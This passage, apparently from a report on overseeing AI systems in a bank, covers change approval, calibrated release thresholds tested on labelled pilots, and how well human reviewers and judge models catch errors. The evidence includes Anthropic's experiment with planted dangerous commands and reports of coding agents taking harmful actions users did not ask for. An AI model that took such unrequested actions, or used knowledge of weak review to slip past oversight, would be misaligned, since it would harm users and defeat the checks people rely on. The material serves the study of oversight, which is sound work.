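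A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance would therefore not cover the card-services assistant, but it would cover a conventional credit-scoring model that supplied the assistant with figures. The agencies still expect banks to determine the right controls for whatever the guidance leaves out, as part of their own risk management. Another American bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), stressed in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the guidance is not enforceable, and announced that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

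The idea of effective challenge is still useful for an assistant. The approver should understand the evidence, have no stake in the launch date and be able to refuse. A developer who has worked on the new version for three months is a poor choice, as is a senior manager who cannot read the test results.

But if this person has to sign every correction to a help page, they will soon sign without reviewing the changes carefully. The bank needs a way to approve routine changes in advance.

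### Clearing changes in advance

American medical device rules offer one. The maker of an AI-enabled device normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews a set of future changes together with the device, and the maker can then carry them out without asking again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives such a plan three parts:

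| Part of the plan | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited number of specific changes, each of which the maker can test |
| Modification protocol | The data, test methods and pass marks for each change, and how the maker will release it and inform users |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the maker will reduce the risks |

The FDA's August 2025 edition of the guidance keeps these parts.

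A plan might let the maker retrain its model on new data of the same kind, or accept images from another brand of scanner, but it cannot change what the device is for. If a retrained model misses the pass mark, the maker has departed from the plan and will probably need new permission to release it. The maker can't lower the pass mark afterwards so that the model passes. The FDA will also consider plans that let software make the changes automatically, and suggests that makers set clear limits on how much these updates can change.

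Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised between 2023 and 2025. The researchers called this a possible missed opportunity and could not identify why so few manufacturers used the plans. One possible reason is that a manufacturer has to know a year or two ahead which changes it will want and how it will test them.

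A bank can write its own plan and revise it whenever it likes, as long as somebody independent approves the revision. An invented version for the card-services assistant might look like this:

| Change | Who clears it |
|---|---|
| Return to the last approved version | The employee on duty, immediately |
| New wording on a help page, with no change to fees or policy | Software, if all the tests pass |
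| New fee table | Software runs the tests, and someone in the pricing team confirms the figures |
| Rewritten instructions for the assistant | A colleague who didn't write them, after the tests |
| New model from the supplier | The independent approver |
| New model, instructions or pass mark for the judge | The independent approver, after the bank has validated the judge again |
| New tool, higher refund limit or new type of decision | The independent approver, after the bank has graded the new outputs by the cost of a mistake |

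The first line is there because of what happened at OpenAI. If restoring the old version needs the same signatures as releasing a new one, customers keep getting the faulty version while the bank collects the signatures.

Where possible, software should assign the class based on which files, settings and permissions have changed. If developers choose the class themselves, they will be tempted to call a change minor when a deadline is close. Nobody should be able to adjust the classes without leaving a record, either. In the system that Zeloni and colleagues describe, a numbered profile contains all the thresholds, and the software stores a fingerprinted copy of the profile and the test cases with every decision. A manager can still lower a threshold for a release, but an auditor can see when it happened.

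When a change needs a signature, the approver should receive the exact configuration, the results for each type of case with their uncertainty, a list of missing evidence, and the known failures with their estimated cost. If the approver sees only "version 14, tests passed", the signature is not evidence that anyone assessed the change.

### Meta's risk reviews

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has used advance clearance on a far larger scale, reviewing products and features for privacy and safety risks before launch. People used to do almost all of these reviews. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported, citing internal documents, that the company would soon automate up to 90% of them.

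Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review a project if it involves new risks or the team wants more feedback, but this is no longer the default. Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results. But the documents showed that it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

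Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed the report in an interview with the IAPP. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He said people write rules in advance for decisions that need no nuanced discussion, such as those about deleting data, and software applies the rules. Anything the software flags, or that the rules don't cover, goes to a person. He confirmed that the process includes the questionnaire and the instant decision.

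In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation. The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025), citing the New York Times, reported that AI would review low-risk updates, which people would audit later, and that people would still review high or novel risks. *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, a post on the compliance blog Radical Compliance, pointed out that the published parts of the company's memo mentioned automation but not AI, so better ordinary software may explain some of the cuts.

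By March 2026 Meta was describing AI as the core of the programme. Michel Protti (2026), who runs it, wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that the company carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year. In most cases AI makes a first pass, while experts double-check its accuracy and concentrate on new and high-impact problems. Protti said the aim was for manual processes to become "the fallback — not the default". He reported that the system finds risks earlier and applies standards more consistently, but gave no false-pass rate or catch rate. He also didn't make clear whether the experts check every case before launch, which would be human approval, or only a sample afterwards.

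The critics' best argument is that product teams are poorly placed to judge which changes need human review. Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta doesn't primarily judge them on privacy. He said some past self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. An automated reviewer relies on questionnaire answers from people who want to launch. If a company with 20,000 reviews a year cleared 90% of them automatically, and 1% of those were high-risk, 180 high-risk changes a year would skip human review.

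Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) go further in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, written for the privacy group EPIC. They argue that AI only reproduces patterns and therefore cannot identify new risks, which is too sweeping a claim about current models. They argue more convincingly that a system trained on Meta's past approvals would learn to approve the kinds of product that Meta should have stopped. They want regulators to require risk assessments and companies to publish them.

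The FDA's approach avoids part of this problem because the regulator, not the product team, agrees to the classes beforehand. A company without such a regulator could have independent staff review a random sample of the changes that software cleared, and publish or at least record how often a change was assigned to the wrong class.

### Whether outside approval helps

The largest body of evidence on approving changes comes from ordinary software. DORA, a research programme now part of Google, surveys technology workers about how often their teams release software, how long a change takes to go live, how quickly they recover from a failure, and what share of changes cause one.

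*Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reported from these surveys that teams needing outside approval, such as from a manager or a change board, released less often, took longer to release and recovered more slowly from failures. Their changes failed about as often as other teams' changes. Teams whose members reviewed each other's work, or that had no approval process, performed better overall. DORA's 2019 report found that organisations with heavy outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, and again found no sign that formal outside review went with fewer failures.

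These are correlations in what people reported about their own teams. A company may have set up a change board because its systems kept failing, or because it runs old, fragile software that would be slow to change even without one. The board might then be preventing failures that the comparison cannot show. DORA counts a change as a failure if it degrades a service and needs fixing, but an assistant that refuses credit slightly too often could run for months before anyone called it a failure. Most of the teams in these surveys were releasing conventional software, which behaves the same way each time it gets the same input.

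The finding is still worth taking seriously because it has a plausible explanation. When approval is slow, teams save up their changes and submit them together. A large bundle is harder to test and undo, and if something goes wrong, nobody knows which change caused it. OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked good alone.

A committee that meets once a month would probably be the worst arrangement for the bank, because it would have an hour to discuss all of a month's changes. A single independent approver who understands the tests and can answer the same day would let the team submit the new model and the rewritten instructions separately. The bank could then switch on the new model for a small share of customers, and test the new instructions once it knows how the model behaves. Using a single approver is compatible with the American guidance, since the Federal Reserve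 judges validation by how rigorous and effective the review is, not by where the reviewers sit in the organisation.

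## Choosing which outputs go out without review

After the bank approves a version of the assistant, it has to decide which of that version's answers can go out without review. Usually, a model judge or the assistant itself scores each answer from 0 to 1, and software releases those that reach a set threshold and sends the rest to reviewers.

### What a high score proves

A score of 0.95 means a 95% chance of being right only if the score is calibrated, that is, if about 95% of the answers that score 0.95 are correct. The bank can check this only by having people label some of those answers.

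In *Beyond accuracy: what AI assurance needs to establish in public services*, Yorke (2026) tested a rule that flagged a model's label for human review if it scored below 0.99. GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight set-ups. Some gave the model examples, and one asked it to reason step by step. All eight agreed with human coders about equally often, on 68.2% to 70.3% of the questions. Yorke then applied the same rule to each set-up.

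| Set-up | Labels flagged for review | Accuracy of all labels | Accuracy of unflagged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 36.0% | 69.6% | 83.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.9% | 68.5% | 68.7% |

The share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% across the eight set-ups. If the bank's scores behaved like this, rewriting the assistant's instructions could cut the billing answers held for review from 2,880 a day to 72, with almost no change in accuracy. Even in the default set-up, about one in six labels that scored at least 0.99 differed from the human coders' labels.

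Part of the difference may come from how the software extracted the score. It read a probability at one position in the model's output, which could come before the final label when the model reasoned first. A bank's engineers could easily make the same mistake, and the scores would still look normal.

People often use agreement between several runs instead of a score, but it has the same weakness. All eight set-ups gave the same label to 908 questions, and 191 of those labels differed from the human one. Scores can also be less reliable when a wrong answer is well written. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), the decision model Jev chose the better of two responses. Its confidence was worse at separating its right choices from its wrong ones when style favoured the wrong response (AUROC 0.76) than when the styles matched (0.84).

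The bank therefore needs labels on answers that its rule would release. It can't use the assistant's overall accuracy instead, because the released answers are a selected group. It can't use reviewers' corrections to held answers either.

### From Chow's rule to tested thresholds

In 1970, long before language models, C. K. Chow worked out when a recognition system should refuse to answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) explains that Chow's rule assumes a refusal causes more loss than a correct answer and less than a wrong one. If the loss from a refusal is a fraction c of the loss from an error, the system should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below c. With c at 0.2, it answers yes or no only if it is more than 80% sure, according to *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020). If the reviewer is perfect, this is the same comparison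 of review cost and expected loss that the bank used to sort its decisions.

Chow assumed that the system knows the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off.

Chow's rule also leaves out how well the reviewer would handle the case. Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel described in 2018, takes this into account. The system learns from past human decisions as well as from correct answers, so it can decide a case itself, even with low confidence, if people usually do worse on such cases. A bank would need records of its reviewers' decisions and which ones were right.

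Another line of work stopped trusting the probabilities and tested each threshold on labelled cases. *Learn then Test* (2021), by Angelopoulos and colleagues, treats every candidate threshold as a hypothesis that the data must support. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, applied this kind of testing to model judges that choose the better of two summaries. They wanted the judges to agree with people at least 90% of the time on the comparisons they decided. With 500 labelled comparisons in each run, they repeated the experiment 1,000 times:

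| How they set the threshold | Comparisons decided | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Accept GPT-4's choice if its confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Use the lowest threshold that met the target on the labelled sample (GPT-4) | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Test the thresholds, and try cheaper judges before GPT-4 | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The second method fails because it tends to pick a threshold that did well in the sample by chance. The bank could easily make this mistake because it would have labelled data and a result that met the target. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, found the same problem with Jev and a rival called Laya. Thresholds they chose this way fell short of the promised accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations, while those chosen with *Learn then Test* met it in all 190.

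A cautious estimate helps even with a modest number of labels. With about 100 labels, Li, Miao and colleagues reduced the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5% by requiring a lower confidence bound to meet the target. Their system sent uncertain cases to a stronger model rather than a person.

Recent judges such as *SCOPE* (2026) also limit the error rate among the cases they decide. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) lets an uncertain judge search the web before it flags a case for human review, but no humans reviewed the flagged cases in its experiments.

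### Testing a whole set of rules

Cho and Sun apply this kind of testing to rules that also limit the number of attempts. The guarantee depends on the organisation making some choices before it sees any results.

1. **List the candidate rules.** Each rule combines a threshold with a limit on attempts. Cho and Sun used three thresholds (0.90, 0.95 and 1.00) and limits from one to ten attempts, which makes 30 rules. The organisation also sets α, the highest released error rate it will tolerate, and δ, the risk it accepts of choosing a rule that exceeds α.
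2. **Run a pilot.** Software assigns one threshold at random to each pilot task. The assistant keeps trying until an answer reaches that threshold or it has used all ten attempts.
3. **Label the first answer that passes.** This is the answer the rule would have sent out. If it passed on the third attempt, the label counts for every rule with that threshold and a limit of three or more. Rules with lower limits would have sent the task to a person. The pilot ends after a number of labels fixed in advance.
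4. **Test each rule.** Suppose experts labelled R answers that a rule would release and found B of them wrong. The test calculates p = P(Bin(R, α) ≤ B), the chance of seeing B or fewer errors in R answers if the true error rate were exactly α. A small p is evidence that the true rate is lower.
5. **Correct for the number of rules.** With 30 rules, a bad one could easily pass by luck. The method gives each rule a weight w, with all the weights adding up to 1, and takes the rules in order of p/w, smallest first. It approves a rule if p ≤ δw/W, where W is the total weight of the rules it has not yet approved, and stops at the first failure.
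6. **Choose among the approved rules.** The organisation adopts the one with the highest automation rate in the pilot, counting tasks on which no answer passed. If the test approves nothing, every case goes to a person.

The fifth step is a weighted form of a correction that Sture Holm published in 1979. Cho and Sun reserve a third of the weight for the rules that allow all ten attempts, because these rules release the most answers at each threshold.

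In symbols, the guarantee is

P( b(π̂) ≤ α · r(π̂) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here π̂ is the chosen rule, r(π̂) is its automation rate, and b(π̂) is the share of all cases in which it releases a wrong answer. Dividing b by r gives the released error rate. With α at 5% and δ at 10%, at least 90% of pilots run this way would end with a rule whose long-run released error rate is no more than 5%. The guarantee doesn't mean that any particular answer has a 95% chance of being right.

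Suppose the bank tolerates a 2% released error rate on billing answers and sets δ at 10%. It allows one attempt per answer, assigns 600 questions to each of three thresholds, and has experts label the 1,260 answers that pass.

| Threshold | Answers released | Wrong | Observed error rate | p | Highest p allowed | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 450 (75%) | 3 | 0.7% | 0.020 | 0.033 | Yes |
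| 0.99 | 270 (45%) | 1 | 0.4% | 0.028 | 0.050 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 540 (90%) | 7 | 1.3% | 0.154 | 0.100 | No |

The bank adopts the 0.95 rule, which releases 6,000 of the 8,000 daily billing answers without review. Reviewing the other 2,000 takes 5.6 reviewers, compared with 22.2 for all 8,000.

The rule with the lowest threshold failed even though its observed error rate was within the tolerance. A rule with a true error rate of 2% would produce seven or fewer errors about 15% of the time, so the evidence was too weak. With six errors instead of seven, p would have been 0.085, and the bank could have released 90% of its answers. The bank can run a new pilot with more labels, but it shouldn't keep adding labels to the old one until the rule passes, because repeated testing makes a bad rule more likely to pass by chance.

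### How many labels a rule needs

The arithmetic is simplest for one rule that the bank chose beforehand. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in n released answers would be 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 10% at n = 45, so 45 labelled releases without an error show, with 90% confidence, that the rate is below 5%. Showing a rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes 299, and each error found raises the number:

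| Errors found | Labels needed for "below 5%" at 90% confidence | Labels needed for "below 1%" at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 299 |
| 1 | 77 | 473 |
| 2 | 105 | 628 |

These are minimum numbers, and a bank that planned on 45 labels would reject many acceptable rules. If 3% of the answers a rule releases are wrong, the rule is within the 5% tolerance, but a sample of 45 would be free of errors only about a quarter of the time. The bank would need roughly 650 labels to have a 90% chance of approving that rule, and roughly 2,800 if 4% of the answers were wrong.

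The number rises so quickly because chance variation in an observed error rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so the bank needs four times as many labels to halve it. Cho and Sun call the gap between the tolerance and the true error rate the quality margin, Δ. The variation has to be small compared with Δ, so the number of labels grows roughly in proportion to 1/Δ². In their simulation with a 10% tolerance, 600 labels were enough at a margin of five points, but a margin of one point took 16,300. They also prove that no other way of choosing answers to label can avoid this growth in general, even if the AI system can run unlimited extra tasks.

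Improving the assistant may therefore be cheaper than collecting more labels. If the bank lowers the error rate among released outputs from 4% to 3%, it needs about a quarter as much evidence for approval.

### Results on financial questions

Cho and Sun tried the method on MultiHiertt, a set of questions about company reports that often require combining figures from several tables. The small model gpt-5.4-mini wrote the answers, and the stronger gpt-6-luna scored them and suggested corrections. On the first attempt, 53.6% of the answers were right. After ten attempts, 88.7% were right, so releasing every answer would still have exceeded the 5% error tolerance.

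Cho and Sun had 7,495 of the 8,495 questions available for choosing a rule and used the other 1,000 to test the result. They ran 30 pilots at each number of labels. For comparison, they tried simple rules that release an answer after several high scores in a row.

| Rule | Automation rate | Released error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tested rule, 1,000 labels | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Tested rule, 2,000 labels | 11.5% | 1.2% |
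| Tested rule, 3,000 labels | 17.5% | 1.2% |
| Tested rule, 5,000 labels | 24.2% | 1.2% |
| At least 0.90, three times running | 86.9% | 8.2% |
| At least 0.95, five times running | 76.9% | 5.7% |
| A score of 1.00, three times running | 1.3% | 0% |
| A score of 1.00, five times running | 0.1% | 0% |

The automation rate rose because more pilots ended with an approved rule, not because each pilot gradually released more answers. With 1,000 labels, three of the 30 pilots approved a rule that released 25% of the answers, and the other 27 approved none. With 5,000 labels, 29 pilots approved that same rule, which requires a score of 1.00 once in up to ten attempts. An organisation runs only one pilot, so with 1,000 labels it would most likely have ended without an approved rule.

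The method needed so many labels partly because it tested rules that could not pass. The lower thresholds released most answers, so they used up most of the labels. Judging by the automation rates in the table, no more than about 130 of the first 1,000 labels could have been for the rule it eventually selected. After the correction for 30 rules, that rule needed 88 labelled releases without an error to pass, or 128 with one.

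If the organisation had chosen only this rule before testing, the rule would have passed a test on 200 labelled releases about 96% of the time, assuming a true error rate of 1.2%. A bank could use a small first pilot to find a promising rule and a second pilot with new cases to test it.

The 1.2% error rate is less certain than its repetition in the table suggests, because it comes from three wrong answers among the 250 test questions that the rule released. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25% to 3.5%, all within the 5% tolerance. The 5.7% error rate for the rule based on five scores of at least 0.95 is too close to 5% to prove that rule unsafe. The two rules based on three scores of at least 0.90 or 0.95 clearly exceeded the tolerance.

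The labels were also cleaner than a bank's would be. Cho and Sun took them from the benchmark's answers, corrected the grading program, and checked the results against the reports with an AI tool. A researcher settled the ambiguous cases. They excluded 377 questions that had no reliable answer, but a bank has to respond to customers who ask such questions.

They then ran the method on 1,676 especially hard questions. With a 5% tolerance, it approved no rule in any of the 30 pilots, even with 800 labels. The strictest rule was probably good enough, since only 1.5% of the answers it released in the full calibration data were wrong. But it released just 18% of the answers, so too few of the labels were for answers it would release. With a 10% tolerance, the minimum number of error-free labels fell from 88 to 43, and the method approved the rule in 22 of the 30 pilots. The average automation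 rate was then 10.6%.

Labelling could still pay off quickly for the bank. At one minute per answer and $40 an hour, labelling 5,000 answers would cost about $3,300. Releasing a quarter of the billing answers without review would save 2,000 minutes of review a day, worth about $1,300. The bank would recover the labelling cost in less than three days, or in about 25 days if two experts each spent five minutes on every answer.

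### Routing by score in breast screening

The MASAI trial, a randomised trial in breast screening, tested routing cases by AI score. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, an AI risk score determined whether one or two would read it, as Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

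*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment. The closest equivalent at the bank would be a wrong answer that passed every check and was discovered only later. The detection figures below come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026).

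| Measure | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The trial ruled out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers, as it was designed to do. It doesn't show that AI support reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Sánchez notes that none of the analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

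This is strong evidence that an organisation can use a score to decide how much human attention a case gets, but weaker evidence for releasing cases with no review, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. It also doesn't separate the effect of the routing from the effect of the marks on the images, which may have helped radiologists find more cancers.

A Spanish trial came closer to release without review. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) compared an AI strategy with standard double reading on the mammograms of 31,301 women. In the AI strategy, the software classed low-risk mammograms as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. This reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers. But it also raised the share of women called back for more tests by 14.8%, and it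 failed the trial's test for an acceptable recall rate. The same women's mammograms were also read the standard way, so the trial was not randomised.

### Groups, changes and wrong labels

Like the assistant's overall error rate, the released error rate is an average that can hide a group with a much higher rate. Brom and Weigang set a threshold for Jev on English requests that was meant to guarantee 95% accuracy, but accuracy reached that level in only eight of 51 other languages and regional versions. If the bank serves customers in several languages, it has to test the rule in each. To show an error rate below 5% in ten groups, with 90% confidence for all ten at once, it would need at least 90 labeled outputs per group with no errors among them, or 900 in total.

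The average also counts every error equally, so a wrong date matters as much as a false promise of a $150 refund. The bank may therefore want to set a lower error limit for answers that mention money.

Cho and Sun's guarantee applies only while the live cases resemble the pilot and the models and instructions stay the same. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent run of Google's mammography system at two British screening services in 2023, using a threshold the team had set with data from 2016. The system recommended recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had to reset the threshold after about two weeks.

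The system still separated cancers from healthy cases about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both periods, but its threshold was now wrong. A bank that tracks only how well its judge ranks answers could miss the same problem. In the older data, a newer scanner model had also raised the system's recall rate from 6.3% to 10.9%. A bank could see a similar shift if customers moved from its website to its phone app and began sending shorter messages. Brom and Weigang found that ordinary typing mistakes were enough to invalidate a guarantee based on clean text.

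Updating the scoring model also changes which outputs pass a given threshold. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of a mammography model on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the share with the top score barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. But 24 of the 200 interval cancers lost the top score and 23 others gained it, which comparing the totals alone would not have shown. The bank should therefore repeat the pilot after any model update and keep sampling released answers in between.

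Finally, the method assumes that the experts' labels are correct. In the bank's pilot, experts found three errors among the 450 answers released under the 0.95 rule. If they caught only 60% of the errors, as the bank assumes for its ordinary reviewers, there were actually five. The p-value would then be 0.11 instead of 0.020, and the rule would have failed. The bank can reduce this risk by giving the labellers more time than ordinary reviewers and using two per answer, as it does when it validates a judge. The labellers also need to agree before the pilot on what counts as wrong, such as whether to include an accurate answer that leaves out a fee, because the definition can change whether a rule passes.

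## How often human approvers catch errors

The bank's calculations have mostly assumed that reviewers catch 60% of wrong outputs. The lower figure of 13.6% comes from an experiment in which people decided whether to approve a coding agent's actions.

### One dangerous command

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command or let its judge model decide. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the two. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved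 it.

The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the judge model blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other missed, which is enough to calculate the rest of the table.

| | Judge blocked | Judge allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

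Testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the judge allowed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked. Requiring approval from both the judge and a tester would have raised the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 to 943. A bank that has people review decisions after an automated check may also catch few additional errors, because the errors that the check misses may be hard for people to see too.

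Testers also caught a smaller share of the dangerous commands later in a session. They stopped about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the judge's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the command's position at random. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, some of the drop reflects differences between testers rather than how long they had worked.

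Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the results to explain why it was making the judge the default for most of its subscribers. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. A developer with a real database at risk might read more carefully, although people who know they're being evaluated may also be more careful than usual.

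A more serious gap is that the comparison doesn't report how often the judge blocked sound commands. A judge that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053. In an earlier test on its employees' work, Anthropic found that its judge stopped few sound actions, but that test used different actions from this experiment.

The task was also coding, where anyone who knows what a command does can see from the prompt that it is dangerous. A reviewer at the bank can't tell a duplicate refund from a valid one without opening the account. The bank's reviewers could therefore do worse than the testers if they read only the proposal, or much better if they check the records.

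Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. A model graded the harm in each from 0 to 10, where deleting rows from a live database counts as 7. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the judge. This agrees with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for riskier work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

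### What an approval rate can show

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic thinks this suggests that many people click by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone can't prove it, because most commands are harmless.

The bank would have the same problem. If 3% of the assistant's credit-limit decisions are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of all decisions. Among reviewers who never stop a correct decision, one who catches 60% of the errors approves 98.2%, and one who catches 13.6% approves 99.6%. The approval rates of a perfect reviewer and a very poor one therefore differ by less than three percentage points, and stopping a few correct decisions by mistake would hide even that difference.

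Users treat plans differently from commands. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they evidently read some of what the agent shows them. But the 39% may include plans rejected because the user preferred another approach or changed her mind, so it isn't a catch rate. Plans also concern things users already have opinions about, unlike the exact wording of a command.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands of this type, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off. A bank can prevent its employees from turning off an approval step, but it has much less control over whether they read the screen before they click.

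Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. This is compatible with the experiment, because checking one important change is different from answering a fiftieth prompt. But Anthropic gives no catch rate for that kind of review, so the advice rests on judgement.

### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

Reviewers can also fail while paying little attention to the AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Most of the researchers work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

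The researchers first had 528 members of the public play the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much borrowed money to return, as a stand-in for repaying a loan. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality among its inputs, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" model left those two inputs out.

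Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. About a third had no AI, a third saw the fair model's grades and a third saw the generic model's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. Everyone earned more for choosing applicants who had done better.

The professionals followed the fair model and the discriminatory one equally often. Even when the model clearly graded one applicant above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following either model every time.

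This weak influence still changed who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians. Their own preferences affected their choices about as much with either model as without one.

Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow advice from software, and say they did not find automation bias. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. They also said they got no feedback on whether their decisions turned out well. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission unit that reported on the work, concluded that human oversight alone is not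 enough to prevent discrimination.

The experiment can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because no single choice between two applicants was provably discriminatory. Choosing from a pair also differs from approving a decision that the software has already proposed, and the payments averaged only about €4 to €6. But the result does show that overturning decisions isn't proof of independent judgement. If the bank's staff overturned a third of the assistant's credit refusals, they could be doing so for customers who resemble themselves and confirming the rest.

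### 1.2 seconds per claim

Some doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, apparently worked under more time pressure than people in any experiment. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on the insurer's internal records. A program called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the code for a treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers that treatment necessary. If the codes don't match, the claim goes to a company doctor, who signs the refusal to pay.

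Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former employees said that doctors signed in batches without opening the patient's file, and one former Cigna doctor said that 50 claims took ten seconds. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many cases each had handled.

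One of the refusals concerned Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland whose own doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test found a deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer who read his medical record found it justified. Van Terheyden was unusual in pursuing an appeal, since Cigna expected only about 5% of people to do so.

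Cigna calls the reporting distorted. It says PxDx is simple sorting technology that involves no AI or algorithms and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that 94% of the claims it checks are paid automatically. Cigna adds that the review happens after treatment, so nobody is denied care, and that a doctor's office can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. It also says its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, and it told PropPublica that it was "incorrect" to say they rejected claims without examining them. But Alan Muney, who developed the system at Cigna, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

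Whether the program counts as AI matters little here, because a person's signature is the same check whatever produced the recommendation. The larger gap in the evidence is that nobody has published how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong. Most may have been correct under Cigna's coverage policies. But a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim could not have found an error that was visible only in the patient's record, as van Terheyden's was.

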